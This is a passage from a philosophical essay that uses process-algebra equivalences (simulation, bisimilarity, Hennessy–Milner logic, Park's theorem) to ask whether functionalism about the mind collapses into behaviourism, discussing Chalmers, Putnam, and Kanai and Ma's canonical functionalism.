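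It still fails to separate Cara from Ben. Cara has an open state like his, so she can simulate him. He can simulate her by pairing his open state with her settled one, since both can only say "well" next. Van Glabbeek's algebraic laws show what has gone wrong. Simulation equivalence obeys the law

ax + a(x+y) = a(x+y),

which allows us to delete the option of doing a and then having fewer choices whenever there is an option of doing a and then having more. Ready simulation obeys the same law if x and y start with the same actions. With x = bc and y = bd, the law deletes the state in which Cara has made up her mind. Bisimilarity needs only four laws for finite processes like these: the order and the grouping of the options do not matter, repeating an option changes nothing, and neither does adding a process that can do nothing.

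A 2-nested simulation is a simulation that pairs only states that are simulation equivalent. Cara's settled state cannot simulate Ben's open state, so a 2-nested simulation cannot pair them, and this distinguishes Cara from Ben. It does not distinguish Dan from Eve. Dan's settled state can simulate Eve's open state even when she says "well" and falls silent, because he can say "well" too, and still being able to say yes afterwards does not break the simulation.

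### A bisimulation game

A bisimulation is a single relation that is a simulation in both directions, and two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. De Frutos Escrig and colleagues note that bisimilarity is the only equivalence in the spectrum with no non-trivial ordering underlying it. One system can simulate another and have more options besides, but bisimilarity has no such one-way version.

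The lecture slides *Bisimulation, Games & Hennessy Milner logic* present bisimilarity as a game between two players, here called the attacker and the defender. In each round, the attacker chooses one of the two current states and makes a move from it. The defender must make a move with the same label from the other state, and the game continues from the two new states. The defender loses if they cannot match a move and wins if the game goes on forever. Two states are bisimilar exactly when the defender has a winning strategy.

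Here is a game between Dan and Eve.

1. The attacker chooses Dan, who hears the question and settles on yes. The defender has only one reply: Eve hears the question and remains open.
2. The attacker switches to Eve, who says "well" and has nothing more to say. The defender must have Dan say "well", which leaves him about to say yes.
3. The attacker switches back to Dan, who says yes. Eve cannot, so the defender loses.

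The attacker had to switch sides twice to distinguish Dan from Eve. A simulation game allows no switches, and 2-nested simulation allows one, which is enough to distinguish Cara from Ben but not Dan from Eve. Each further level of nesting allows one more switch, and bisimilarity sets no limit. It is hard to see why a theory of mind would allow seven switches but not eight, so a functionalist who accepts nested simulation has little reason to stop before bisimilarity.

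### Hennessy–Milner logic

Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner devised a small logic for describing what a process can do. Its formulas are T, which is always true; aφ, which is true of a state that can do a and reach a state where φ is true; the conjunction φ∧ψ; and the negation ¬φ. For example, a¬bT is true of a process that can do a and then be unable to do b, so it is true of ab+a and false of ab.

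The formula a(bcT ∧ bdT) is true of Ben and false of Ann. It requires a state after the question from which both answers are still possible. Cara satisfies a¬bdT, because she can hear the question and then be unable to say "well" and no. Ben does not. The formula that separates Dan from Eve is

a¬b¬cT.

The formula holds if the speaker can hear the question and reach a state where saying "well" never leaves them unable to say yes. Dan reaches such a state when he settles on yes. Eve doesn't, because she can always say "well" and fall silent. The formula's two negations correspond to the attacker's two changes of side.

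The Hennessy–Milner theorem, as Mennicke states it, says that two image-finite processes are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas. A process is image-finite if any given sequence of actions can lead it to only finitely many states. Bisimilar processes satisfy the same formulas even without this condition, but the converse requires it. Suppose that p and q satisfy the same formulas, and p can do a and reach p′. Let q₁, …, qₙ be the states that q can reach by a. If none of them satisfied the same formulas as p′, we could choose for each qᵢ a formula φᵢ true of p′ and false of qᵢ. Then a(φ₁∧…∧φₙ) would be true of p and false of q, contrary to assumption. So some qᵢ satisfies the same formulas as p′. The same argument works for the moves of q, so the relation of satisfying the same formulas is a bisimulation.

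The proof needs finitely many qᵢ because a formula can join only finitely many others. Without this limit the theorem fails. Suppose one creature picks a number and hums that many notes, while a second does the same but may instead hum for ever. Each formula describes only a fixed number of notes ahead, so a creature that has picked a large enough number satisfies it if and only if one that will never stop does. The two creatures therefore satisfy the same formulas, but they are not bisimilar. The attacker can start the endless hum, and the defender must respond by picking a number, after which its own hum will eventually end. A logic that allows infinite conjunctions can distinguish the two creatures. Systems with finitely many states are always image-finite, so the restriction matters only to someone who thinks that a mind has infinitely many possible states.

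### Finding the equivalences that hold for a given pair

Each equivalence in the spectrum corresponds to a set of formulas, and finer equivalences correspond to larger sets. This suggests comparing two systems by finding the simplest formulas that distinguish them, instead of testing every equivalence separately. Bisping and Nestmann turned this idea into an algorithm in *A Game for Linear-time–Branching-time Spectroscopy* in 2021. The name "spectroscopy" comes from optics. In the *Introduction* to a draft of his thesis, Bisping compares the method to the analysis of light, where colours that seem different in kind turn out to be mixtures of measurable wavelengths.

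With David Jansen, they then corrected the algorithm and proved that it works. Bisping, Jansen and Nestmann (2021), in *Deciding All Behavioral Equivalences at Once*, give each formula a price made up of six numbers. These count the levels of observation, the levels of conjunction, two kinds of positive branch in a conjunction, the levels of negation, and the depth of observation under a negation. An equivalence sets a limit on each number. For the equivalences in this section, the limits on negation make the difference:

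| Equivalence | Levels of negation allowed | Depth allowed under a negation | A formula it does not allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | none | – | a¬bT |
| Ready simulation | 1 | 1 | a¬bdT |
| 2-nested simulation | 1 | any | a¬b¬cT |
| Bisimilarity | any | any | – |

The algorithm plays a version of the bisimulation game in which the attacker builds a formula move by move. The attacker claims that a state p differs from every state in a set Q, and may observe an action, split the claim into a conjunction or negate it by changing sides. There can be several minimal winning formulas. One of the paper's examples compares a machine that behaves as a(b+c)+ad with one that behaves as a(b+d)+a(c+d). The formula a¬dT separates them with one negation and no branching, and a(bT∧cT) separates them with branching and no negation. So the machines are neither failures equivalent nor simulation equivalent.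 The finest equivalence that holds between them is completed trace equivalence.

The first version of the game was too slow for many real systems. *Process Equivalence Problems as Energy Games* (Bisping 2023) gives the example of Peterson's protocol, a method for stopping two programs from using the same resource at once. The protocol can reach ten states by internal steps, and the old game had to consider all 115,975 ways of dividing ten states into groups. It grew to 266,973 positions, and the program ran out of memory. The 2023 version gives the attacker a budget of six numbers, and each move uses up some of it. The smallest budgets with which the attacker can win show which equivalences fail, so the program doesn't need to build and store the formulas. The method shows that the protocol and its specification can simulate each other but that no finer equivalence holds, because the specification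 guarantees some progress that the protocol does not.

The new algorithm takes time exponential in the number of states. This is about as good as possible for the whole spectrum, because trace equivalence for nondeterministic systems is PSPACE-hard. Bisimilarity and simulation equivalence are finer than trace equivalence, yet checking them takes only polynomial time, and the thesis chapter *Approach* describes a polynomial-time version of the method for that part of the spectrum. So, given complete descriptions of two nondeterministic machines, a behaviourist who relies on traces faces a harder computation than a functionalist who relies on bisimilarity.

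Bisping and Jansen extended the method to systems with silent steps in *One Energy Game for the Spectrum between Branching Bisimilarity and Weak Trace* (2024), and *Weak Spectroscopy* formalises that version in the proof assistant Isabelle. In *Galois Energy Games* (2025), Lemke and Bisping proved that a more general class of such games is decidable, again with a proof in Isabelle. Bisping's *Energy Games for Generalized Equivalence Checking* (2026) gives an overview of the approach and describes a browser tool that lists the relations holding between two finite-state processes. A functionalist could use the tool to find out which invariance principles require two such processes to have the same experience. It is useful for testing small examples, but nobody has a description of a brain that it could take as input.

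### What an observer would have to do

Van Glabbeek also describes what an observer would need to detect these differences. For simulation equivalence, the observer needs a duplicator, which makes any number of copies of the process in its current state. If the observer copies Ben just after the question and lets every copy run, some copies say yes and others say no. Copies of Ann made at the same moment all give the same answer. For ready simulation, the observer also needs the lamps that show which actions are available.

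An undo button can replace the duplicator. The machine keeps its past states in memory, and pressing the button takes it back one step. If the observer goes back to the moment just after the question and lets the speaker continue, Ben may change his answer but Ann never will. Her answer can change only if the observer goes back to before the question. We can do such things with a computer program, by saving its state and restarting it, but not with a person.

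Even an observer with a duplicator and lamps cannot tell Cara from Ben, or Dan from Eve. To recognise the state in which Dan has settled on yes, the observer must know that *every* "well" from that state leads to yes. A thousand copies that all say yes make this very likely but do not guarantee it. For 2-nested simulation, van Glabbeek has to imagine a machine that displays which negation-free formulas are true of its current state, and he calls this lookahead "rather unnatural". Bisimilarity needs global testing, the power to ensure that copies of the process explore every possible outcome of chance.

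Milner justified global testing by supposing that the weather determines which move a process makes when it has several with the same label. If there are only finitely many kinds of weather and we can control which one occurs, we can try every experiment in all of them and be certain that we have seen every outcome. Milner later noticed that, under this assumption, a process cannot have more moves with the same label than there are kinds of weather. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou replaced the weather with probabilities. If every move has some fixed chance of occurring, an observer who repeats an experiment often enough can be as confident as they like of having seen them all.

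Bard Bloom, Sorin Istrail and Albert Meyer objected that global testing is unrealistic. They introduced ready simulation, which treats two systems as equivalent if they have the same traces when placed in any larger system that a broad format of rules can define. On their view, the finer distinctions that bisimilarity makes cannot be observed by running programs. Van Glabbeek adds that an observer with Milner's or Larsen and Skou's powers could detect differences that bisimilarity ignores. Someone who controls the weather can find out which weather produces which move, and someone who repeats experiments can estimate the probabilities.

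The objection should persuade a behaviourist, who does not count a difference as behavioural if no realistic observer could detect it. A functionalist can accept everything Bloom and colleagues say about observation and still keep bisimilarity, because whether Dan has made up his mind is a fact about Dan, even if detecting it would require controlling the weather.

Van Glabbeek's addition is harder for the functionalist to dismiss. Suppose one version of Ben says yes 99 times in 100, and another is as likely to say no as yes. They are bisimilar, since each can do whatever the other can. But a strong inclination to say yes seems to be part of a state's functional role, and Putnam's machine tables included probabilities. A functionalist who agrees needs a finer relation that also requires moves to match in probability. Plain bisimilarity suits a functionalist only if the probabilities make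 no difference to the mind or the description leaves them out.

### A state's role

The best argument for bisimilarity rests on the functionalist definition of a state, without reference to observers. Functionalists define a state by how it responds to inputs, what outputs it produces and which other states it leads to, and they define those other states in the same way. Suppose that labels pair inputs with outputs. Then, on any notion of "same role", if two states have the same role, each move of one must match a move of the other that has the same label, and the two moves must lead to states that also have the same role.

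Any relation that meets this condition is a bisimulation by definition, so bisimilarity is the coarsest notion of sameness of role that meets it. The condition rules out simulation, ready simulation and 2-nested simulation as accounts of role, because each gives some pair of states the same role even though one leads to a state whose role the other never reaches. It does not rule out finer relations such as isomorphism. To get exactly bisimilarity, the functionalist must add that there is nothing more to a role than the condition requires.

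Van Glabbeek makes this addition precise by proving that two states p and q are bisimilar exactly when B(p) = B(q), where B(p) is the set of pairs ⟨a, B(r)⟩ such that p can do a and become r. This definition identifies a state with its labelled moves and the states they lead to, which are sets of the same sort. It is circular for a state that leads back to itself. For example, a creature that only ever blinks has B(p) = {⟨blink, B(p)⟩}, a set that contains itself inside one of its members. Ordinary set theory does not allow this, but Peter Aczel's version replaces the axiom of foundation with one on which such equations always have exactly one solution.

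Because the equation has a single solution, distinct states inside a creature can have the same role, which not every functionalist will like. Suppose that another creature blinks in state q, goes to state r, blinks again and returns to q. Both q and r satisfy the same equation as p, so all three states have the same role. The second creature could be said to keep track of whether it has blinked an odd or even number of times, but this never affects what it does. If a mental state is nothing more than its role, the creature has no mental state of having blinked an odd number of times, even though it has two internal states.

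Another worry is that bisimilarity compares states only by the moves they can make next, whereas roles normally include causes as well as effects. Pain, for example, is the state that injury typically produces. Comparing whole systems from their start states partly answers this worry, because it brings many of the causes back in. If the start states are bisimilar, every state that one system can reach has a bisimilar partner that the other can reach by the same actions. But bisimilarity still treats two states of one system as alike if they arise from different causes and have exactly the same future. The drinks machine P has two such states, p2 after it has served tea and p3 after it has served coffee.

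Someone tasting tea could report the taste if asked, so their state has different possible futures from that of someone tasting coffee. The two states count as the same only when the difference between the drinks can never again affect anything the person does. It is fair to ask whether experience could differ even then, but a functionalist who says it could cannot explain the difference by what the states do.

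### The Ramsey–Lewis definition

David Lewis gave functionalists a general method for defining mental states all at once, adapted from Frank Ramsey's treatment of the terms in scientific theories. One takes a theory of how mental states relate to inputs, outputs and each other, replaces each mental term with a variable, and puts "there are states x, y, z, … such that" in front. The result, the theory's Ramsey sentence, contains no mental vocabulary. If x replaced "pain", then pain is the state that plays the role of x. Lewis published this account in the early 1970s, before David Park introduced bisimulation, so the comparison with bisimilarity has to start from the definitions.

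If the theory is the complete table of P, a system satisfies its Ramsey sentence exactly when there are states w, x, y and z such that the system starts in w; a coin takes it from w to x; tea takes it from x to y and coffee from x to z; and these states allow no other moves. The machine P′, which has only one end state, satisfies this sentence because y and z can be the same state. In ordinary logic, "there is a y and there is a z" does not imply that there are two things. If we add that the states must be distinct, P′ no longer satisfies the sentence. In general, a system satisfies the version with distinct states exactly when the part reachable from its start state is isomorphic to the reachable part of the system the theory describes.

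Dropping the requirement of distinctness does not quite take us from isomorphism to bisimilarity. In the Ramsey sentence of P′, tea and coffee lead from x to the same state y. P does not satisfy this sentence, because tea takes it to p2 and coffee to p3, and one variable cannot stand for two states. P′ does satisfy the Ramsey sentence of P, so only one of the machines satisfies the other's sentence, although the two are bisimilar.

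The asymmetry disappears if the variables stand for properties of states instead of single states. P can then satisfy the sentence of P′ by letting y be the property of being p2 or p3. The sentence now requires that anything with property x can make each of the listed moves to something with the right property, and no other moves. Suppose we relate each state in the theory's table to every system state with the corresponding property. The clauses of the Ramsey sentence then require this relation to be a bisimulation that relates the two start states. So a system satisfies the sentence exactly when it is bisimilar to the system in the table, provided that one state may have several of the properties.

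| Variables stand for | Further requirement | P′ satisfies the sentence of P | P satisfies the sentence of P′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| single states | none | yes | no |
| single states | all distinct | no | no |
| properties of states | none | yes | yes |
| properties of states | no state has two of them | no | yes |

The definition therefore fits bisimilarity on only one reading. Lewis identified pain with whatever state occupies the role of pain in a creature, which suggests that the definition is about single states. Reading it as about properties suits functionalists who take being in pain to be the property of having some state with the right role. They might hesitate over a property like "being p2 or p3", but they already accept that pain can be one physical state in humans and another in Martians. It would be odd to allow this variety between creatures and forbid it within a single creature.

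If only roles matter, there is little reason to require distinct states. Common sense holds that pain is not an itch, but it also holds that an itch makes people scratch and pain makes them pull away. No single state could play both roles, so a clause saying that the states are distinct would add nothing. The clause makes a difference only for states like p2 and p3, which have the same future. A functionalist who wants to count those as two mental states has to care about how many states a system has, as well as what they do.

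## Deterministic machines, for which the equivalences coincide

Trace equivalence and bisimilarity differ for Q, which can take a coin and become either a tea machine or a coffee machine, and for Ann, who can hear a question and settle on either answer. Each can take the same action from the same state and end up in different states. This can't happen in a deterministic system, where the current state and the next action determine the state that follows. If every system is deterministic, the equivalences from traces to bisimilarity coincide.

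### Park's theorem

Two deterministic processes with the same traces are bisimilar. Park proved this for finite automata in *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences*, and van Glabbeek gives the proof for deterministic processes in general.

1. Relate a state s of one process to a state t of the other whenever s and t have the same traces. This relates the two start states.
2. Suppose s can do a and become s′. Then a is a trace of s, so it is also a trace of t, and t can do a and become some state t′.
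3. Let ρ be any trace of s′. Then a followed by ρ is a trace of s, and therefore of t. Since t′ is the only state that t can reach by a, ρ is a trace of t′.
4. The same reasoning with s and t exchanged shows that every trace of t′ is a trace of s′. So s′ and t′ have the same traces, and the relation pairs them.
5. The moves of t find matches in the same way, so the relation is a bisimulation.

The drinks machines show why the third step needs both machines to be deterministic, since only P is. Coin–coffee is a trace of both, but when P takes the coin, Q may respond by moving to q1, where it can't serve coffee, or to q2, where it can't serve tea. Park also proves a one-way version that requires only one machine to be deterministic. That machine can simulate any machine that has no traces beyond its own. So P can simulate Q, although Q cannot simulate P.

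Since the rest of van Glabbeek's spectrum lies between trace equivalence and bisimilarity, two deterministic processes with the same traces are equivalent under every equivalence in the spectrum. For failures equivalence, this is because a deterministic process can be in only one state after a trace σ, and it can do a there exactly when σa is also a trace. Its traces therefore determine what it may refuse. Given that P is deterministic, all 22 of its failure pairs follow from its four traces.

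The theorem also applies when labels pair inputs with outputs. *Reactive concurrent programming revisited* studies a programming language in which a program responds to each input with exactly one output and one continuation. Two such programs are trace equivalent exactly when they are bisimilar. The paper remarks that this "reduces considerably the debate" over what program equivalence should mean. The equivalences can also coincide for processes that take silent steps, which are internal moves that an observer cannot see. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) proves a similar result for determinate processes, where any two states that a process can reach by the same visible actions are bisimilar when we ignore silent steps.

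### A machine with redundant memory

Isomorphism does not coincide with the other equivalences, even for deterministic machines. In *Canonical Functionalism*, Kanai and Ma give the example of a machine that reads 0s and 1s and displays "even" or "odd". Each 1 changes the display, and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

| State | Display | On input 0 | On input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | even | go to b | go to c |
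| b | even | go to a | go to d |
| c | odd | go to d | go to a |
| d | odd | go to c | go to b |

No sequence of inputs will ever reveal whether the machine is in a or in b. Both display "even", and the same inputs always take them to states with the same display. The same is true of c and d. Merging a with b and c with d gives a machine with two states:

| State | Display | On input 0 | On input 1 |
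|---|---|---|---|
| E | even | stay in E | go to O |
| O | odd | stay in O | go to E |

We can turn these machines into labelled transition systems by labelling each arrow with its input and the display in the state it leaves, as in a —1/even→ c. If the larger machine starts in a and the smaller one in E, they have the same traces. They are therefore bisimilar, since both are deterministic. They are not isomorphic, because one has four states and the other has two.

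Kanai and Ma call the difference between a and b an implementation-level distinction, but it does carry some information. If the larger machine starts in a, it will be in a or c after an even number of 0s and in b or d after an odd number. Its state therefore records whether the number of 0s was even or odd, though its behavior can never reveal this. For deterministic machines, isomorphism adds only differences of this kind and differences in unreachable states. Any two deterministic machines with the same traces become isomorphic once we discard their unreachable states and merge states with the same future behavior.

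A different kind of isomorphism does coincide with the other equivalences if the observer can see a little more. Vaandrager (1991), in *Determinism → (event structure isomorphism = step sequence equivalence)*, describes systems by event structures, which specify the events that can occur, which of them depend on which others, and which exclude each other. Suppose one creature can hum and tap at the same time, while another can do them in either order but never together. If each action is treated as indivisible, the creatures have the same traces. But an observer who notes when each action begins and ends may see the first creature start tapping before it stops humming. Vaandrager proves that, for deterministic systems, observations like these determine the whole event structure up to isomorphism.

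So a behaviourist who watches actions begin and end can learn some causal facts about a deterministic system, namely which of its actions depend on which others. But the event structure contains only the system's visible actions. It leaves out the parity machine's memory of 0s and everything else that happens inside and never makes a difference outside.

### Complete dispositions

Functionalists usually state their view with deterministic automata. Chalmers's finite-state automaton has one rule for each combination of state and input, and the rule gives one next state and one output. Putnam's machine tables are the same if we leave out the probabilities.

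A functionalist might hold that bisimilar states have the same experience because they have the same role, while a behaviourist might hold that trace-equivalent states do because only dispositions matter. For deterministic automata, these principles are equivalent by Park's theorem. A functionalist who individuates the states of such a machine by their roles is therefore a behaviourist about its complete dispositions, meaning what it would output after every finite sequence of inputs, including those it will never receive.

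This is awkward for functionalists, who introduced inner states to improve on behaviourism. They were right that no behaviour goes with a single belief, such as the belief that it will rain, but this is an objection to defining mental states one at a time. A complete set of dispositions belongs to a person's total state, which includes all their beliefs and desires. Two people who differ in any of these will have different dispositions, unless the difference can never show up in anything they do. The functionalist needs a reason to think that differences that can never show up in behaviour matter, and bisimilarity does not provide one.

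### Putnam's reduction and Chalmers's repair

Putnam reached the same conclusion by another route in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that any ordinary object implements every finite automaton, but recognised that this argument works only for automata without inputs and outputs. For automata with inputs and outputs, he claimed only that an object implements one if its outputs depend on its inputs in the right way. Having a certain functional organization is then just having certain dispositions to behave, so "'functionalism', if it were correct, would imply behaviorism".

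In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir points out that trying to stop the argument by requiring inputs and outputs of a particular physical kind, such as movements of the limbs, makes the problem worse. If every object has the same inner organization as a person, then only limbs and senses would account for the mental difference between people and rocks. The requirement would also mean that a robot with metal arms could never be mentally equivalent to a human being.

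Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, gives an example that makes Putnam's claim look wrong. One automaton outputs zero for every input. Another exhaustively tests whether its input number is prime, outputting zero at every step, and then outputs zero whatever the result. Their outputs depend on their inputs in exactly the same way, yet it is hard to believe that most simple systems that implement the first also implement the second.

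Putnam's proof fails because it again matches only a single run, so it guarantees nothing about inputs the system doesn't receive. But Chalmers shows how to repair the proof by adding two simple parts to the system. One is an input memory, which, like a recording, goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. The other is a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it.

We set the dial to 1 and pick a starting state S of the automaton. After the inputs i₁, …, iₙ, the system is in the physical state [1, i₁, …, iₙ]. We pair this with the state that the automaton reaches from S on the same inputs. The memory gives each sequence of inputs its own physical state, so each physical state is paired with only one automaton state, and every further input leads to a physical state paired with the correct automaton state. If the automaton cannot reach some state from S, we pair that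 state with dial position 2 and an empty memory, and continue in the same way until every automaton state has been paired.

This pairing covers inputs that the system never receives, so it meets Chalmers's requirements for implementation. A zero-outputter with a recorder and a dial therefore implements the prime-tester. Similarly, if minds depend on finite-state automata, any two people who would behave alike in all circumstances are mentally alike, as long as each carries a video camera and a dial. Chalmers admits that requiring a camera does little to help a functionalist avoid behaviourism.

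Chalmers does not discuss bisimilarity, but under it even the camera is unnecessary. He needs the camera because his definition of implementation assigns each physical state to a single state of the automaton, and a plain zero-outputter has too few states to cover those of the prime-tester. A bisimulation can pair one state with many, so we can relate the zero-outputter's only state to every state of the prime-tester, and all the moves will match. A functionalist who relies on bisimilarity therefore has to treat the plain zero-outputter and the prime-tester as equivalent.

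### The argument from minimal automata

Chalmers also gives a separate argument, not found in Putnam, that needs neither cameras nor dials. It has three premises:

1. A system's cognitive properties arise from its implementing some finite-state automaton.
2. Any two finite-state automata with the same input/output dependencies implement a common simpler automaton that has those dependencies too.
3. If a system implements two automata that each suffice to produce its behaviour, and one of these implements the other, then the system's cognitive properties arise from the simpler one. The added structure is irrelevant detail.

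Suppose two systems have the same dispositions, and their cognitive properties arise from automata G and H respectively. By premise 2, G and H both implement some simpler automaton F with the same dependencies. By premise 3, the cognitive properties of both systems arise from F, so the systems have the same cognitive properties.

Nobody in this dispute needs to reject premise 2, a standard theorem about automata that one proves by merging states with the same future, as in the parity machine. Putnam in effect rejects premise 1, since he took the behaviourist conclusion as a reason to give up functionalism. Chalmers also rejects premise 1, but he keeps functionalism and replaces finite-state automata with combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of component values. He calls premise 3 plausible but allows that a functionalist could reject it instead. Someone who takes isomorphism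 as the standard would reject premise 3, because on their view extra states may affect the mind even if they never affect behaviour. A behaviourist can accept the conclusion without relying on any of the premises.

Premise 3 is much easier to accept for the parity machine than for the prime-tester. If a creature spent its life testing numbers and saying "zero", premise 3 would imply that all its arithmetic is irrelevant detail and that whatever mind it has arises from an automaton with a single state. A finite-state automaton doesn't capture the difference between a calculation, which we might count as a cognitive achievement, and a redundant memory, which we might not. In both cases, several states have the same future. Whether they are idle duplicates or stages of a calculation depends on how the states are made up of parts, which a finite-state automaton doesn't specify. This is a good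 reason to follow Chalmers in rejecting premise 1.

### Canonical functionalism

Kanai and Ma took the opposite course in May 2026 and made the minimal automaton the basis of their theory. They describe a deterministic system S by a set X of states, a start state x₀, a transition function δ and an output function o. Let δ*(x, w) be the state that S reaches from x after a finite sequence of inputs w. The complete future behaviour of x is the function b_x given by

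b_x(w) = o(δ*(x, w)).

Two states are equivalent if they have the same complete future behaviour. The canonical functional structure Can(S) of a system S consists of the states that S can reach from x₀, with equivalent states merged. Canonical functionalism is the view that this structure is the functional organization relevant to consciousness. On this view, if functionalism is true at all, any two states with the same complete future behaviour have the same conscious properties, even if they belong to different systems.

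Kanai and Ma's main theorem is that two deterministic systems with the same possible inputs and outputs have isomorphic canonical structures if they have the same complete behaviour B from their start states. They prove this by building a machine from B alone. Its states are the behaviours B_u that remain after each input history u, where B_u(v) = B(uv). On input i it goes from B_u to B_ui, and in state B_u it outputs B(u). For either system S, the proof maps the state that S reaches after u to B_u. Two states of S map to the same remaining behaviour exactly when they are equivalent, so Can(S) is isomorphic to the new machine. The two canonical structures are therefore isomorphic to each other. Kanai and Ma note that the construction is close to classical results about automata and claim novelty only for its use in a theory of consciousness.

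A lookup table that lists only a current output for each current input will usually lack the memory of a conscious system, and so have a different canonical structure. By the theorem, a complete table, with an entry for every possible history and a rule for moving to the next entry, has the same canonical structure as the system whose behaviour it reproduces. A canonical functionalist therefore cannot deny that it is conscious just because it is a table. Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who grants consciousness to the original system but denies it to the table must name a further property that the table lacks. They do not say that such tables are conscious.

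They also maintain that canonical functionalism is not behaviourism. Their first reason is that it concerns everything a system would do under all possible inputs, not just what it actually does or a finite sample of responses. But behaviourists were concerned with dispositions too, so this does not distinguish the two views. Canonical functionalism fits Chandaria and colleagues' description of analytic behaviourism as a "shallow functionalism", on which a system's overall profile of dispositions matters and its internal structure plays no part in constituting mental states.

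Their other reason is that the canonical structure has states and transitions, and so is more than a catalogue of outward behaviour. The proof of their own theorem undermines this, because it constructs the states and transitions from B alone. Conversely, two systems with isomorphic canonical structures have the same behaviour, since the isomorphism preserves the start state, the transitions and the outputs. So Can(S) and B contain the same information about a deterministic system. Canonical functionalists can express some ideas more conveniently, such as how many distinctions a system stores, but a behaviourist could define the same quantity as the number of different remaining behaviours.

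As an invariance principle for deterministic systems, canonical functionalism is therefore a form of behaviourism based on a system's complete behavioural dispositions. Kanai and Ma call it "analogous to a behavioral criterion" in the paper that revises it. It still improves on most statements of functionalism, because it is exact enough for us to see that it is behaviourist in this sense.

### Chance, hidden inputs and coarse descriptions

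The collapse requires determinism, so a functionalist might hope that real minds are not deterministic. Determinism here means that a system's reaction to each stimulus is fixed, which differs from the philosophical doctrine that earlier events fix everything that happens. Vaandrager counts a system that can do either a or b as deterministic, even though nothing in the system settles which, because the environment makes the choice. Conversely, even if physics fixes every event, our description of a creature may be nondeterministic because it leaves something out.

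A description can make a deterministic machine look nondeterministic by leaving out an input. Suppose Ann's answer depends on the temperature when she hears the question, and Ben's on the temperature when he says "well". Each says yes if it is warm and no if it is cold. If the description omits the temperature, both are nondeterministic and have the same traces, and only a finer equivalence captures the fact that Ann makes up her mind earlier. If we include the temperature in the labels, both become deterministic and their traces differ. For example, if it is warm when the question is asked but cold when they say "well", Ann says yes and Ben says no. A behaviourist who knows about the temperature can therefore detect the difference as well as a functionalist can, like the observer in Milner's scenario who controls the weather.

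A description may instead group together distinct states of the system. Suppose a creature starts in one of two microscopic states, u and v. From u it goes through u₁ and u₂ and says yes, and from v it goes through v₁ and v₂ and says no. In both cases it hears the question in the first step and says "well" in the second. Suppose also that our description groups u with v. If it distinguishes u₁ from v₁, the creature looks like Ann, who settles on an answer when she hears the question. If it groups u₁ with v₁ and distinguishes only u₂ from v₂, the same creature looks like Ben. So the difference between Ann and Ben can come from how we group states. A functionalist may have a reason to prefer one grouping, but the equivalence cannot provide that reason.

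The remaining possibility is real chance. Suppose that nothing anywhere settles Ann's answer until she hears the question, or Ben's until he says "well", and that each answer has a probability of one half. Then Ann and Ben have the same traces with the same probabilities, and no further input would distinguish them. The speakers themselves still differ, because Ann passes through a state in which her answer is certain before she says "well", and Ben does not. They are therefore trace equivalent but not bisimilar, and a functionalist can disagree with a behaviourist about whether they must have the same experience.

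Chance would also make canonical functionalism differ from behaviourism. Kanai and Ma define it only for deterministic systems, though they expect applications to need probabilistic versions. They compare it with computational mechanics, a theory that groups the histories of a random process when they give the same probabilities for the future. Under this grouping, Ann and Ben are the same, because after the question each has an even chance of saying yes. Kanai and Ma prefer to start from a system's internal states. If we merge the internal states that give the same probabilities for the future, Ann has six states and Ben has five, because she has two states after the question and he has one. Ann and Ben then behave the same but have canonical structures that are not isomorphic, so the theorem does not extend to probabilistic systems.

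It would be strange if the difference between functionalism and behaviourism depended on physics in this way. Suppose we replace the chance events in Ann and Ben with number generators whose hidden settings fix the results in advance. Both are then deterministic, and whenever their settings lead to the same answer, they have the same traces and so are bisimilar. Few functionalists would want the mental difference between deciding early and deciding late to disappear just because a deterministic but unpredictable process has replaced a random one.

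Even with real chance, bisimilarity does not distinguish a person from every lookup table either. Any transition system, with or without chance, is bisimilar to a tree whose states are the system's possible runs from the start, since we can pair each run with the state in which it ends. A table for a person whose states change partly by chance would have to list runs through those states as well as the conversations they produce, and make its random choices at the same points. It would still be a lookup table, and it would be bisimilar to the person.

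## Which events count as observable

A complete lookup table is bisimilar to a person only if the labels record only inputs and outputs. If the labels also recorded the firing of single neurons, they would distinguish the two, because the table has no neurons. Every equivalence from trace equivalence to bisimilarity compares systems by their labels, so an invariance principle must specify an interface as well as an equivalence. An interface is the chosen set of inputs, outputs and interventions used to tell states apart.

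### Labelling a register

Suppose that each of the two parity machines, which display whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, has a register that holds one bit. In M, the version with four states, the register changes whenever the machine reads a 0. In N, the version with two states, it always holds 0. Both start with "even" on the display and 0 in the register. This is what happens when they read two 0s:

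| What the labels include | Trace of M | Trace of N |
|---|---|---|
| input and display | 0/even, 0/even | 0/even, 0/even |
| input, display and register | 0/even/0, 0/even/1 | 0/even/0, 0/even/0 |

If the labels leave out the register, M and N have the same traces, and because both are deterministic, they are also bisimilar. If the labels include it, their traces differ. Every equivalence from trace equivalence to bisimilarity therefore separates M from N only when the labels include the register. For deterministic machines, the choice of interface matters far more than the choice among these equivalences.

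A richer interface always gives a relation at least as fine. Suppose two systems are bisimilar when the labels include the register's value. If we delete that value from every label, each move still has its match, so the systems remain bisimilar. Deleting it also preserves trace equivalence. An invariance principle therefore becomes weaker as its interface becomes richer, just as it does when its equivalence becomes finer.

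However, the two choices do not combine into a single ranking. M and N are bisimilar without the register but not trace equivalent with it. Now consider Ann and Ben, the speakers who settle on an answer at different times. If each has a register that always holds 0, they are trace equivalent with the register in the labels but not bisimilar even without it. So bisimilarity at a poor interface is neither coarser nor finer than trace equivalence at a rich one, which makes "behaviourist" and "functionalist" relative terms. If brains are deterministic, someone who compares only traces but labels every neuron will distinguish more brains than someone who insists on bisimilarity but labels only bodily movements.

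Changing a register can also reveal differences that reading it cannot. Suppose two more parity machines have registers that always agree with their displays, with 0 for even and 1 for odd. One machine computes its display from the register, while the other copies its display into the register. An observer would never find a difference by reading both parts. But if an experimenter sets the register to 1 while the display is even, the display changes only in the machine that computes it from the register. Such an intervention can be treated as one more input, so a labelled transition system can include it without any new theory.

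### The mechanism-enriched structure

In *Canonical Functionalism*, Kanai and Ma recognised that different interfaces can give one system different canonical structures, and that a theory of consciousness must commit to one. Their revised version, proposed in June 2026, adds internal interventions and readouts so that mechanisms such as feedback loops can count.

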